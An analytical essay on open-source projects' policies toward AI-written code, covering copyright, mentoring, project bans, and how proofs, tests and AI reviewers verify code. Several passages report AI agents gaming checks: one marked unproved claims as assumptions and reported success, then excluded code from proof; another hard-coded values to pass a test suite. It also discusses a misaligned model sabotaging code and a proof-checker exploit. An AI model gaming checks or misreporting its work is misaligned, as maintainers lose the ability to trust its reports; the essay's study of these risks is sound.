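A programmer who adapts a function from another open-source project can use option (b), because they know where the function came from and on what terms. If the function came from a model, they usually can't tell which programs in the training data shaped it or what licences those programs had. Option (c) requires a person to have certified the code earlier, which a model can't do. That leaves (a), but lawyers still disagree about how far prompting a model makes someone the creator of its output.

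QEMU's developers reasoned this way in a documentation patch that proposed banning AI-written code. They thought nobody could credibly certify (b) or (c) for a model's output, and hoped to revisit the ban in a few years if the legal uncertainty had shrunk. Their policy described the copyright and licence status of AI output as "ill-defined with no generally accepted, settled legal foundation". NetBSD, an operating system, treats such output as "presumed to be tainted code", which its developers may commit only with prior written approval from the core team. Gentoo, a version of Linux, has cited similar copyright worries, and RedMonk lists it with QEMU and NetBSD among the early bans.

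One legal worry is that a model might reproduce a distinctive piece of somebody else's program. If the original licence doesn't permit the project's use, the owner could demand that the project remove the code, and perhaps sue. Projects have always trusted contributors' signatures, but a signature on AI-written code is based on less knowledge, because even an honest contributor may not know whether the model copied something, though they would generally know if they had copied it themselves.

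The other worry is that nobody may own the output. *Corporate Linux* (2026), from the personal blog LPAR, explains that purely AI-generated material gets no copyright in the United States. It quotes US Copyright Office guidance that people who use AI in a work can claim copyright in their own contributions, and should specify those contributions when they apply to register the work.

This matters most to projects like Linux, whose licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Copyright makes that requirement enforceable. LPAR raises the concern that if nobody can tell which parts of Linux a model wrote, nobody will be able to claim copyright in any of it, and companies will be free to keep their versions closed.

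That fear goes well beyond the guidance, which lets people keep their rights in whatever they wrote. Linux contains decades of code written before language models existed, and its version history shows who added it. A company that wanted to escape the GPL would have to find and replace all of that code. The problem is more serious for a new project that a model wrote almost entirely, which may have little human-written code to protect. LPAR also concedes that the courts haven't settled the matter.

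QEMU's own developers have since given the best reply to the copyright argument. In *QEMU relaxes policy on AI-generated contributions*, Bonzini (2026) agreed in May that the legal question was still open, but argued that the balance of risk had changed. Projects that accepted AI-assisted code hadn't run into serious legal trouble, and organisations such as the software company Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. Bonzini added that volunteers don't have a company's lawyers to defend them, and even a baseless dispute would distract them from QEMU for a long time.

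The lack of trouble so far is only moderate evidence, because most AI-written code is new and the owner of a copied passage may take years to notice it. Bonzini's proposal doesn't need conclusive evidence, because it allowed AI help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes, which QEMU could easily remove if a problem emerged. It required a maintainer's prior agreement for core code, which could be very hard to remove years later because other code comes to depend on it.

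In December 2026 QEMU replaced its ban on AI-generated contributions with limited acceptance, according to *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site OpenNET. Contributors must mark what they used AI for and take responsibility for the result. The developers haven't agreed on larger changes and have put off that decision.

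The copyright status of AI output doesn't become clearer as models improve. But Bonzini wrote that a blanket ban was easy to maintain while AI output was rarely usable, and became harder to justify as the tools improved. Suppose a project expects copyright disputes to take 20 hours a year on average. A ban makes sense if AI-written changes would save the project 10 hours a year, but the same legal risk no longer justifies it if better models raise the saving to 200 hours.

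That calculation persuades only people who see copyright as a risk to weigh against benefits. Someone who thinks contributors can't honestly sign the certificate for AI output will object just as much if the AI saves 200 hours.

### Review as an investment in people

The programming language Zig has one of the strictest AI bans. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Cro (2026) explains the ban on behalf of the foundation that develops Zig. A maintainer can often make a change faster than they can help a newcomer get it right. Zig's team helps newcomers anyway, because a few become trusted regulars who do far more for the project than their first pull request did. Cro compares this to poker, in which "you play the person, not the cards".

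Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maintainer could write a fix in one hour but needs four hours to help a newcomer get theirs merged. The project loses three hours by helping. If one newcomer in 20 stays and later does 100 hours of useful work, the project gets back an average of five hours per newcomer, for a net gain of two. If only one in 50 people who relay a model's answers stays and does the same amount of work, the project gets back two hours per person, for a net loss of one.

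Godot's maintainers add that reviewing is tedious, and that they find it rewarding mainly because they may be teaching a future maintainer. They find it demoralising to put that effort into comments that a contributor merely passes to an LLM, which in their view "can't learn from specific feedback".

Maintainers can partly get around that limitation by adding their advice to the project's instruction file for coding agents. The advice then applies to later contributions too, if the contributor's tool follows the file. But updating the file doesn't give the project a new member who can review other people's code.

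A better reply is that people who use AI can also learn. Someone may use a model to get started, read the reviewer's comments carefully and become a regular contributor. Cro accepts that a good contributor could in theory use AI, but thinks it "simply irrational for us to bet on LLM users" while Zig has plenty of other volunteers. Most of the AI-written pull requests Zig had received were bad. Some looked fine until the discussion showed that the contributor was passing on a model's mistaken answers, and a few of these contributors had claimed that no AI was involved.

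Cro is also applying a version of the authorship rule, but to the person instead of the code, using AI authorship to predict whether a newcomer will become a good long-term contributor. The prediction may well be right for Zig, but Cro gives no figures for how many AI users and non-users stay. Its accuracy could also change as more programmers learn to program with AI.

If better models cut the review of an AI-written fix to half an hour, the project in the example would save half an hour even if the sender never contributed again. But a maintainer willing to use the same model could produce the fix in about the same time, and spend their teaching time on people who want to learn. The outsider's contribution would then be useful mainly if it revealed a problem that the maintainers didn't know about.

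It is hard to tell how much good work Zig's ban has turned away. According to Willison (2026), the makers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, made their own copy of Zig compile Bun four times as fast. They said that because of the ban, they didn't plan to offer the improvement to Zig. A core contributor to Zig replied that the team would have refused the patch anyway because it affects the language's design. The ban can therefore stop people from offering a change, but this case doesn't show that Zig lost one it wanted.

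### Objections of conscience

Some people refuse AI-written code because they think companies built the models unfairly. In *AI generated content in the Godot Game Engine codebase*, a discussion on Godot's forum, one user objects to "using the work of others without informed consent". The same user would accept AI help with the engine if the training data were public and had a licence that allowed sharing and use, and if people reviewed the code.

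Training a model differently could meet that condition, but making it more capable would not. Even then, a smaller objection would remain. Many open-source licences let people reuse code only if they keep the author's copyright notice, and a model that has learned from thousands of programs doesn't normally show whom to credit for a given function.

People also object to how companies sell the models. LPAR cites a report that Torvalds ends each session with an automated clean-up lasting a couple of hours, which is more work than a free service allows. If this became normal, volunteers might need a paid subscription to keep up with other contributors. Good models that run on people's own computers would weaken this objection, but they wouldn't resolve the one about training.

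Other maintainers consider writing code by hand part of the project's purpose. Hora and Robbes quote the policy of the file-sharing program copyparty, which advertises "100% organic, free-range, human-written software!" The social network Mastodon generally doesn't encourage AI-assisted contributions because its maintainers want to reinforce genuine human interaction. Evidence about defects is irrelevant to these preferences because they aren't predictions about defects.

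One reply is that refusing a patch doesn't change how anyone trains a model. By the time the patch arrives, the company has trained the model and the contributor has paid for it. Petridis (2026), who works on GNOME, a desktop for Linux, answers in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want* that the point of AI policies is to shape social norms. A norm can influence what people regard as acceptable even if no single refusal has a measurable effect.

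I find a different reply more convincing, that a ban imposes the maintainers' moral views on people who may not share them. A maintainer who objects to AI can stop using it and leave AI-written patches to other reviewers. If the whole project refuses AI-written patches, its users may wait longer for fixes. This delay matters most for a security flaw in widely used software, as Stenberg argued about curl.

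Volunteers aren't obliged to merge anyone's code, and open-source licences let dissatisfied users make their own version of the program, called a fork. In July 2026, Torvalds told critics of AI in Linux to "Fork it. Or just walk away." Users who want AI-written fixes that a project refuses can also fork it, although maintaining a separate version takes far more work than sending a patch.

### From reasons to rules

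The objections about copyright and conscience apply even to a flawless patch, and so does much of the objection about training. Projects can therefore keep their bans as AI-written code improves without misjudging its quality. Their rules still differ a good deal.

| Project | AI-written code | Disclosure of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Zig | Refused | Not applicable |
| Servo | Refused | Not applicable |
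| Godot | Refused, apart from minor help such as code completion | Required |
| QEMU, since December 2026 | Small changes accepted | Required |
| Linux | Accepted if the submitter reviews it and takes full responsibility | Maintainers plan to drop the required tag |
| CPython | Accepted if the submitter reviews it and can explain it | Optional |

The two full bans differ in scope. Servo, a browser engine, bars contributions that include content from "large language models or other probabilistic tools", according to the catalogue Open Source Says No. Zig's *Code of Conduct* restricts how people work as well as what they submit. Within Zig's official spaces, contributors may not use a language model to correct spelling, translate a message, find bugs or brainstorm ideas that they then share, and they may not discuss their use of chatbots.

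Cro's training argument supports only part of Zig's ban. It explains why Zig's maintainers want to talk directly to newcomers, but it is a poor reason to reject a bug report from an experienced programmer who used a model to find a real fault. Although a simple, total ban may prevent arguments about exceptions, it could also keep away useful reports like those curl now receives from people who use AI.

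Godot's rules match its stated reasons more closely. Contributors may use AI for minor jobs such as completing a line or finding and replacing text, but must disclose it. They may not send AI-written messages to maintainers, though they may machine-translate something they wrote themselves. People with three or fewer merged pull requests need permission before they add features or substantially reorganise code, so that they start with bug fixes and documentation and get to know the maintainers. This rule applies to handwritten code too, which makes sense if the aim is to train people.

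Outlook Respawn reported that, under Godot's earlier policy, pull requests that disclosed AI use made up only 1.27% of those merged in recent releases. The figure excludes any undisclosed use.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a sign-off line, because "Only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin". The person who submits the change must review all the generated code, make sure its licence is compatible with the kernel's, and add their own sign-off. These rules make the submitter responsible, but they don't explain how to find out whether a model has copied something.

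The Linux project has also asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag to AI-assisted patches. At a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026, the maintainers decided to drop the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in a forthcoming version had the tag, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the tag, and others left it out on purpose. By mid-October, several prominent maintainers had backed the change, but nobody had merged it.

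According to a report that LPAR quotes, Linux maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, although Slashdot's headline implies that they no longer want to know about AI use. They suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, and leaving it out of the permanent record. Reviewers would have the information when they need it, but it would be harder to compare AI-written and human-written code later, or to remove the AI-written parts for legal reasons.

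The kernel developer Laurent Pinchart argued that clear expectations about AI are worth having even if some people ignore them. Torvalds asks that developers understand what they are doing, but he rejected any rule against particular tools, suggesting sarcastically that developers should also give up compilers to prove that they understand their programs.

Comparing AI to a compiler is a good answer to people who treat using AI as a sign of incompetence. It doesn't answer the copyright argument, because a compiler translates the programmer's own code, whereas a model may reproduce someone else's. It also doesn't answer projects that refuse AI-written code because they want to teach newcomers or object to how companies trained the model.

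### How common bans are

Hora and Robbes started with the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects and left out copies of other projects, those with fewer than 100 commits, and those with no activity in 2026. They then searched contribution guides for words such as "LLM" and "generative AI", read the matches, and looked for separate AI policy files. They found 118 projects with a policy, of which 60 welcome AI assistance, 32 permit it, and 26 (22%) discourage it.

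Only 26 of the 1,000 projects (2.6%) discourage AI, and the search found no policy for 88%. The 26 include Mastodon, which states only a mild preference, and PostgREST, a database tool that expressly forbids AI-assisted content. The search could miss rules that a project keeps on its own website, and it left out projects hosted elsewhere, such as Zig.

Hora and Robbes count 60 policies (51%) as requiring disclosure, but one of them, from the app-building tool Electron, only encourages it.

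*To Ban or not to Ban?* studied the AI policies of 67 software projects. Its researchers found 37 of them among the 800 most-starred GitHub projects, after removing those that weren't software. They found the other 30 by following links in the discussions behind those 37 projects' rules. Forty of the 67 mainly accepted AI-assisted work under special conditions, such as disclosure or proof of testing. Another 14 mainly prohibited it, and 13 relied on the same quality standards as for any other code.

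The 14 bans make up 21% of the sample, almost the same as the 22% that Hora and Robbes found, but this match is weak evidence of how common bans are. Following links favours policies that other projects cite, such as well-known bans. The researchers wanted to understand the range of policies and didn't try to estimate how common each one was. Their groups also aren't sharply separated, since 43% of the projects that accept AI under conditions refuse some kinds of AI input outright, such as pull requests generated entirely by a model.

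On 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans. Visitors suggest a project by pasting its GitHub link, and software then checks its policy, so the count depends on which projects people suggest. The list leaves out Typst, a typesetting program that Hora and Robbes quote as refusing changes implemented by an AI model. It includes Meilisearch, a search engine whose ban covers only contributions from outsiders, and a directory of add-ons for Claude whose maintainers don't want AI-assisted submissions because they receive too many.

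The catalogue's November list also includes QEMU, which dropped its full ban the following month. According to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026), Libreboot, which makes free software for starting up computers, dropped its own ban in November and now aims to reduce AI-written code while allowing exceptions when necessary. By contrast, nyalldawson's *Add QEP428* proposed in the autumn that QGIS, a widely used mapping program, change its AI policy to a strict "NOT ALLOWED".

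## How far checking the code can replace knowing its author

Copyright and the training of newcomers are reasons to refuse AI-written code however well it works. A project that only wants good code can check the code instead, and if the check is strong enough, knowing who wrote the code adds almost nothing to the result. Most checks aren't that strong. Machine-checked proof comes closest, while knowing the author is more useful when the check is ordinary tests or an AI reviewer. Every check works less well against someone trying to get past it.

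### Proofs that a computer checks

In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof took 11 days to write and is 13 million lines long, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take about 150 days, but nobody has to, because the agents wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

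Every step of a Lean proof must follow by fixed rules from earlier steps or from a few axioms. A program called the kernel applies the rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) puts the size of such a kernel at a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. The agents' failed early attempts account for about 7% of the proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, but the agents' confusion doesn't matter if every step in the final version passes.

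An author's reputation is a less reliable guide than a check of the work itself. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, experts spent two months on it before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took more than a year to repair.

People still have to confirm that the agents proved the right statement and made no extra assumptions. A separate tool matched the statement to the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has no unproved placeholders.

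Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list of assumptions matters. The security company got Lean to accept a short, nonsensical proof of the same theorem. Lean can evaluate code from its logical definition or by compiling and running it. For one operation on text, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave the whole string. Combining the two results "proves" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction. The mismatch wasn't in the kernel, and the trick was easy to spot because Lean's list of assumptions had a fourth entry for the compiler.

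The kernel can have bugs too. Lean (2026) fixed one in July that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as proved, even a false one. Lean's developers recommend that anyone who must guard against malicious proofs also run nanoda, a separately written checker that didn't have that bug. But according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, an invalid proof about the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda because of two unrelated bugs.

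Ordinary proof-writing would not have triggered the July bug, because Lean's outer layer normally catches the error before it reaches the kernel. So it still helps to know whether the author was trying to cheat, which matters far more here than whether the author was an AI.

### What a software proof leaves open

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but a program's specification, the exact statement of what the program should do, can be much longer and is easier to get wrong.

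*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) explains that few programs have had such proofs because experts had to write them by hand. Agents have greatly reduced this work. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in SPARK, a form of the language Ada designed for proof. GNATprove, a verification tool, generates small claims about each program, such as that it never reads past the end of an array, and tries to prove each one for every possible input. It proved 49,280 claims, about 44,000 of them about programs that agents had written. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the specifications. For one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, the work took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for comparable work, though this is a single comparison.

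Many of these proofs don't show that the program is correct. For some components, such as the AES encryption routines, GNATprove showed that the code computes the intended function. For the newer encryption schemes and all the network protocols, it showed only that the code won't crash or misuse memory in certain ways, so that code could still give wrong answers.

In SSH, a protocol for logging in to another computer securely, the agent swapped two of the values used to calculate the encryption keys. GNATprove proved every claim, and the opening exchange with another computer seemed to work. Then the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Nobody had included the order of the values in the specification, so there was no claim about it to prove. In FrodoKEM, the agent wrote an encoding step that was right only for the smallest version of the scheme, and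 official test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

The agent also tried to get around the prover. When it couldn't prove some claims, it marked them as assumptions and reported success. The supervisor noticed and added a rule against this. The agent then excluded code from proof in many places instead. Some exclusions are legitimate, so Philipp still relies on a person to review them. A maintainer who receives "verified" code therefore needs the list of assumptions and exclusions, whoever wrote the code.

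Another program, lean-zip, shows how much this list can matter. Claude agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that compressing data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it always returns the original. That theorem alone doesn't show that the program compresses anything, since a program that copied its input unchanged would satisfy it too. This is one reason it is useful that lean-zip also passed zlib's existing tests.

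In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had another Claude agent attack lean-zip with malformed data. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two faults that the proofs didn't cover. One was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. The other was in the part of lean-zip that reads file headers, about which nobody had proved anything. A tiny file claiming to contain an enormous amount of data could crash the program there.

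Large proof tools are another weak point. To prove a claim, GNATprove uses a program called a solver to check whether any input would make the claim false. If the solver finds one, anyone can try it, but if the solver answers "no", there is nothing to inspect. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports wrong "no" answers from four solvers, including Z3, which GNATprove uses. The remedy is to have the solver output the steps of its proof so that a small checker, itself proved correct, can verify them. In Philipp's system, AI agents wrote all the code and all the proofs, including those for the checkers, and people review only the specifications.

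Even that review can be reduced. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), agents verify xv6, a small operating system, and also write the specifications for its individual functions. These specifications have to fit together to prove one theorem about the whole system, so a mistake that puts two parts in conflict makes the final proof fail. No such check would catch a mistake in the top-level theorem itself.

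For components like these, which have a published standard and a stable purpose, a maintainer could reasonably care more about the proof than about the author. Most pull requests aren't like that. Nobody has a formal specification for whether a new feature belongs in Node.js or a screen looks right, and METR's maintainers refused many working fixes because of how they were written.

### Tests and shared mistakes

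A test checks only the cases that somebody chose. Suppose a contributor submits a leap-year function that returns true for any year divisible by 4. The tests check that it returns true for 2024 and 2028 and false for 2025, and they all pass. The function is wrong for 2100, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. But it is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so the error could go unnoticed for decades.

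To catch the bug, a test needs both a year like 2100 and the right expected answer. Only three years in each 400-year cycle would work. A hundred tests with years picked at random from the cycle would miss all three almost half the time, even if every expected answer were correct.

If the same model writes the code and the tests, the tests' expected answers may also be wrong. A model that leaves the century rule out of a leap-year function may also write a test that expects 2100 to be a leap year. The test passes, and a reviewer who sees it may conclude that the author considered century years. If someone later corrects the function, the test fails, which makes the correction look wrong.

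*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives a real example from a Java library. A function was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they had the same contents, but it returned false for "abc" stored in two different ways. A model shown the faulty function and asked for tests wrote one that expected the wrong answer. Across 11 models, faulty code led to more tests like this, and fewer that found the bug, than the corrected version did.

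In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how writing code first affects the tests a model then writes. They collected faulty AI-written answers to programming tasks and put each one into a conversation as though the model had just written it. Tests that the model then wrote in the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults. Tests it wrote in a fresh conversation, from the task description alone, caught 25%. In both cases the tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code, so line coverage, a common measure of thoroughness, did not reveal that they missed most of the faults.

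The model's tests would catch a larger share of the mistakes in everyday code, because the researchers had deliberately kept the faults that were hardest to expose. In the sessions described in *Between the Commits*, Claude's own tests exposed the errors it corrected before saving a commit. But even in the fresh conversation, the model's tests missed three-quarters of the difficult faults, perhaps because a model can misread a description the same way twice. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that giving models a description of the intended behaviour helped but didn't produce reliable tests.

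A better remedy is to get the expected answers from another source. For the leap-year function, a maintainer could compare its results with an established calendar library for every year up to 4000. That would take a fraction of a second and find all 30 wrong answers. Similarly, Philipp's SSH code failed against OpenSSH because OpenSSH's developers hadn't made the agent's mistake.

An agent can also write code to suit tests it already knows. De Moura says that a C compiler built by Anthropic's agents contains values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite, and that it won't work as well on other programs. It is therefore safer to keep some tests hidden from the agent.

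At least one company relies almost entirely on tests. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes an announcement by StrongDM, which makes security software, that no human writes or reviews the code from its "Software Factory". People write the specifications and choose the test scenarios, so the code and the standard it has to meet don't come entirely from the same source. But a fault that the scenarios don't cover could reach customers before any person has looked at the code.

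### Review by other models

A second model can read a change before any person does. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a November test of this on 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. Every patch had passed the original tests for its task, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct after using stricter tests and later checking every label.

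Three Claude models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the project, run commands and write tests, but could not access the internet. The table leaves out medium effort.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches not accepted (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
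| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting, Opus at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches. At 12 cents a review, it may still be worth using. If a sixth of incoming patches are wrong, it cuts the share of wrong patches among those accepted from about 17% to 9%.

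But after a review like this, knowing who wrote the code is still almost as informative as before. In the earlier worked example, 70% of AI-written submissions and 40% of human-written ones were defective. If the reviewer had Opus's error rates at high effort, 53% of the accepted AI-written submissions and 24% of the accepted human-written ones would still be defective, so the gap would shrink only from 30 percentage points to 29. Real submissions would include cruder faults, which a model should catch more often, so this calculation is probably too pessimistic.

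The study may also understate the reviewers' accuracy. A model that checked the labels afterwards classified the tested behaviour as clearly required by the original bug report for only 6 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, and as not required for 32. Opus at high effort accepted one of those 6. Some of the other 49 may have been acceptable, but nobody has established how many.

Across all nine settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. A maintainer who reads only the verdict would miss those defects, so the comments may be the more useful part of the review.

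Adding a second model helps less than expected because the two models often miss the same wrong patches. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 13 patches, but they both missed 21. Some of the overlap probably comes from patches that were hard for any reviewer, or that weren't really wrong. Both models also come from the same company, and the study can't show whether a reviewer from another company would have caught more.

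Opus had probably seen many of the official fixes in training. Given only the bug reports, it could reproduce two-thirds of the new lines in those fixes. This didn't make it a better reviewer, since at high effort it accepted 57% of wrong patches when it could fully reproduce the official fix and 31% when it couldn't. The bugs whose fixes it could reproduce may have been harder, or Opus may have accepted patches because they resembled a fix it remembered.

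### Deliberate harm

The patches in that study were unintentional failures. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Trad and colleagues in which an AI judge averaged only 55.4% accuracy on security patches designed to deceive.

Deliberate faults are harder to find because someone has chosen them with the checks in mind. An accidental bug can turn up anywhere, so even patchy tests have some chance of catching it. As de Moura points out, an attacker can study the tests first, and code review can't reliably detect a deliberately subtle fault. So the miss rates in studies of ordinary bugs are a poor guide to how often checks would miss sabotage.

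Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, asked in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how far anyone should trust a statement that a program contains no hidden sabotage. He suggested that "perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software". He argued that someone could alter a compiler so that it adds a hidden fault to the programs it translates and passes the alteration on to later versions of itself. All the source code, including the compiler's own, would then look innocent. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

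Taken literally, that rules out nearly all software. A later, more practical countermeasure is to build the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler and compare the results. An attacker would then have to tamper with both compilers. Proof alone doesn't remove the problem, because Philipp's SPARK proofs apply to source code, and an unproved compiler produces the program that runs.

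Thompson's advice to trust people also has limits. In March 2024 an engineer named Andres Freund discovered a backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker) in xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan had added it after more than two years of useful work on the project. A ban on AI-written code would not have stopped this, and neither would a rule that favoured known contributors, because Jia Tan had become one. Freund found the backdoor while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower, so the clue came from how the software behaved.

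A model could cause similar harm if someone tampered with it, by corrupting its training data or the service that runs it, or if it were misaligned, meaning that its training had left it with goals its users don't share. Either way, it could write good code nearly all the time, so a long record of good work would be weak evidence of safety, as it was with Jia Tan. If one change in 10,000 is harmful, a project that audits 500 changes and would recognise any sabotage in them has only about a 5% chance of seeing a case.

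Ordinary review is also weaker if the model that wrote the code writes the tests and reviews the patches too, because whoever controls the model controls all three steps. The harm could spread much more widely than harm from one dishonest contributor, since thousands of projects may use the same model in the same week.

This is a reason to care about authorship even after the code has passed its checks, but a poor reason to treat all AI-written code alike. A maintainer would learn more from knowing which model wrote the code, who runs that model, and whether the person or tool reviewing the code is independent. A proof can also help because it applies to every input, including those an attacker might choose, but it protects only against harms that the specification covers. For example, a program proven to compute the right answer can still reveal a secret through how long the calculation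 takes.

### Uses for a record of authorship

Knowing which model wrote a piece of code can also be useful after a merge, when someone discovers a mistake that the model makes repeatedly. If a certain version tends to omit the century rule from leap-year code, the same bug may be in hundreds of unrelated projects. People repeat each other's mistakes too, but no single programmer writes code for that many projects.

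Software teams already handle faulty components this way. The runtime bug that kirancodes reported affected every version of Lean up to that point, so anyone who knows their program uses Lean can tell it needs the fix. For AI-written code, a record of the model and version would similarly give maintainers a list of places to look, though the list would be less exact because a model doesn't make the same mistake every time.

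Suppose a project has merged 250 changes involving dates, and a faulty model version wrote 20 of them. If the project recorded which version wrote each change, a maintainer can start with those 20. If it recorded only an "AI-assisted" tag, and 90% of the changes have it, the maintainer has 225 to read. The tag was informative when few changes had it, but once nearly all of them do, it hardly narrows the search or directs a reviewer's attention. The version remains useful as long as people use many different ones.

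Sometimes a maintainer does not need to know who or what wrote the code. If a mistake always looks the same, searching the code for it is quicker than tracing authorship, and also finds instances that people wrote. Knowing which model wrote the code helps most when the fault takes a different form each time, as with a missing security check.

The simplest record is a commit tag, a line in the commit message that names the model. These lines are often missing, as the searches for traces of AI showed, and anyone can type a false one. Even an accurate tag may not identify the exact version of the model. Shen and colleagues note that the identifier for the Claude model they tested has no date, so they couldn't rule out changes to the model between reviews run on different days.

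*Between the Commits* describes tools that build a more detailed record by combining a project's history with transcripts of its AI sessions. They trace a block of code back to the instruction that led to it. For the leap-year function, that could show whether the person had asked for the wrong rule or the model had supplied it. But someone has to keep the transcripts, which may contain private information.

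A build attestation is a signed statement, usually produced by the system that builds the software, that a particular program file came from a particular version of the source code through a particular process. The statement identifies the file by a digest, a short code calculated from its contents, so an altered file no longer matches. Users can then confirm that the program they downloaded comes from the source code that people reviewed. Even a genuine attestation doesn't show who wrote that source code or whether it is any good.

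A project can also record how it checked the code. Philipp's zero-trust system attaches to each program a list of everything that nobody has proved, and a tool compares the list with the shortcuts in the code. Philipp likens these lists to attestations but concedes that no outside party signs them yet. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends tying each verdict to the exact versions of the code and the checker. With such records, a project that had accepted proofs from strangers could have identified which ones to recheck after Lean's July fix.
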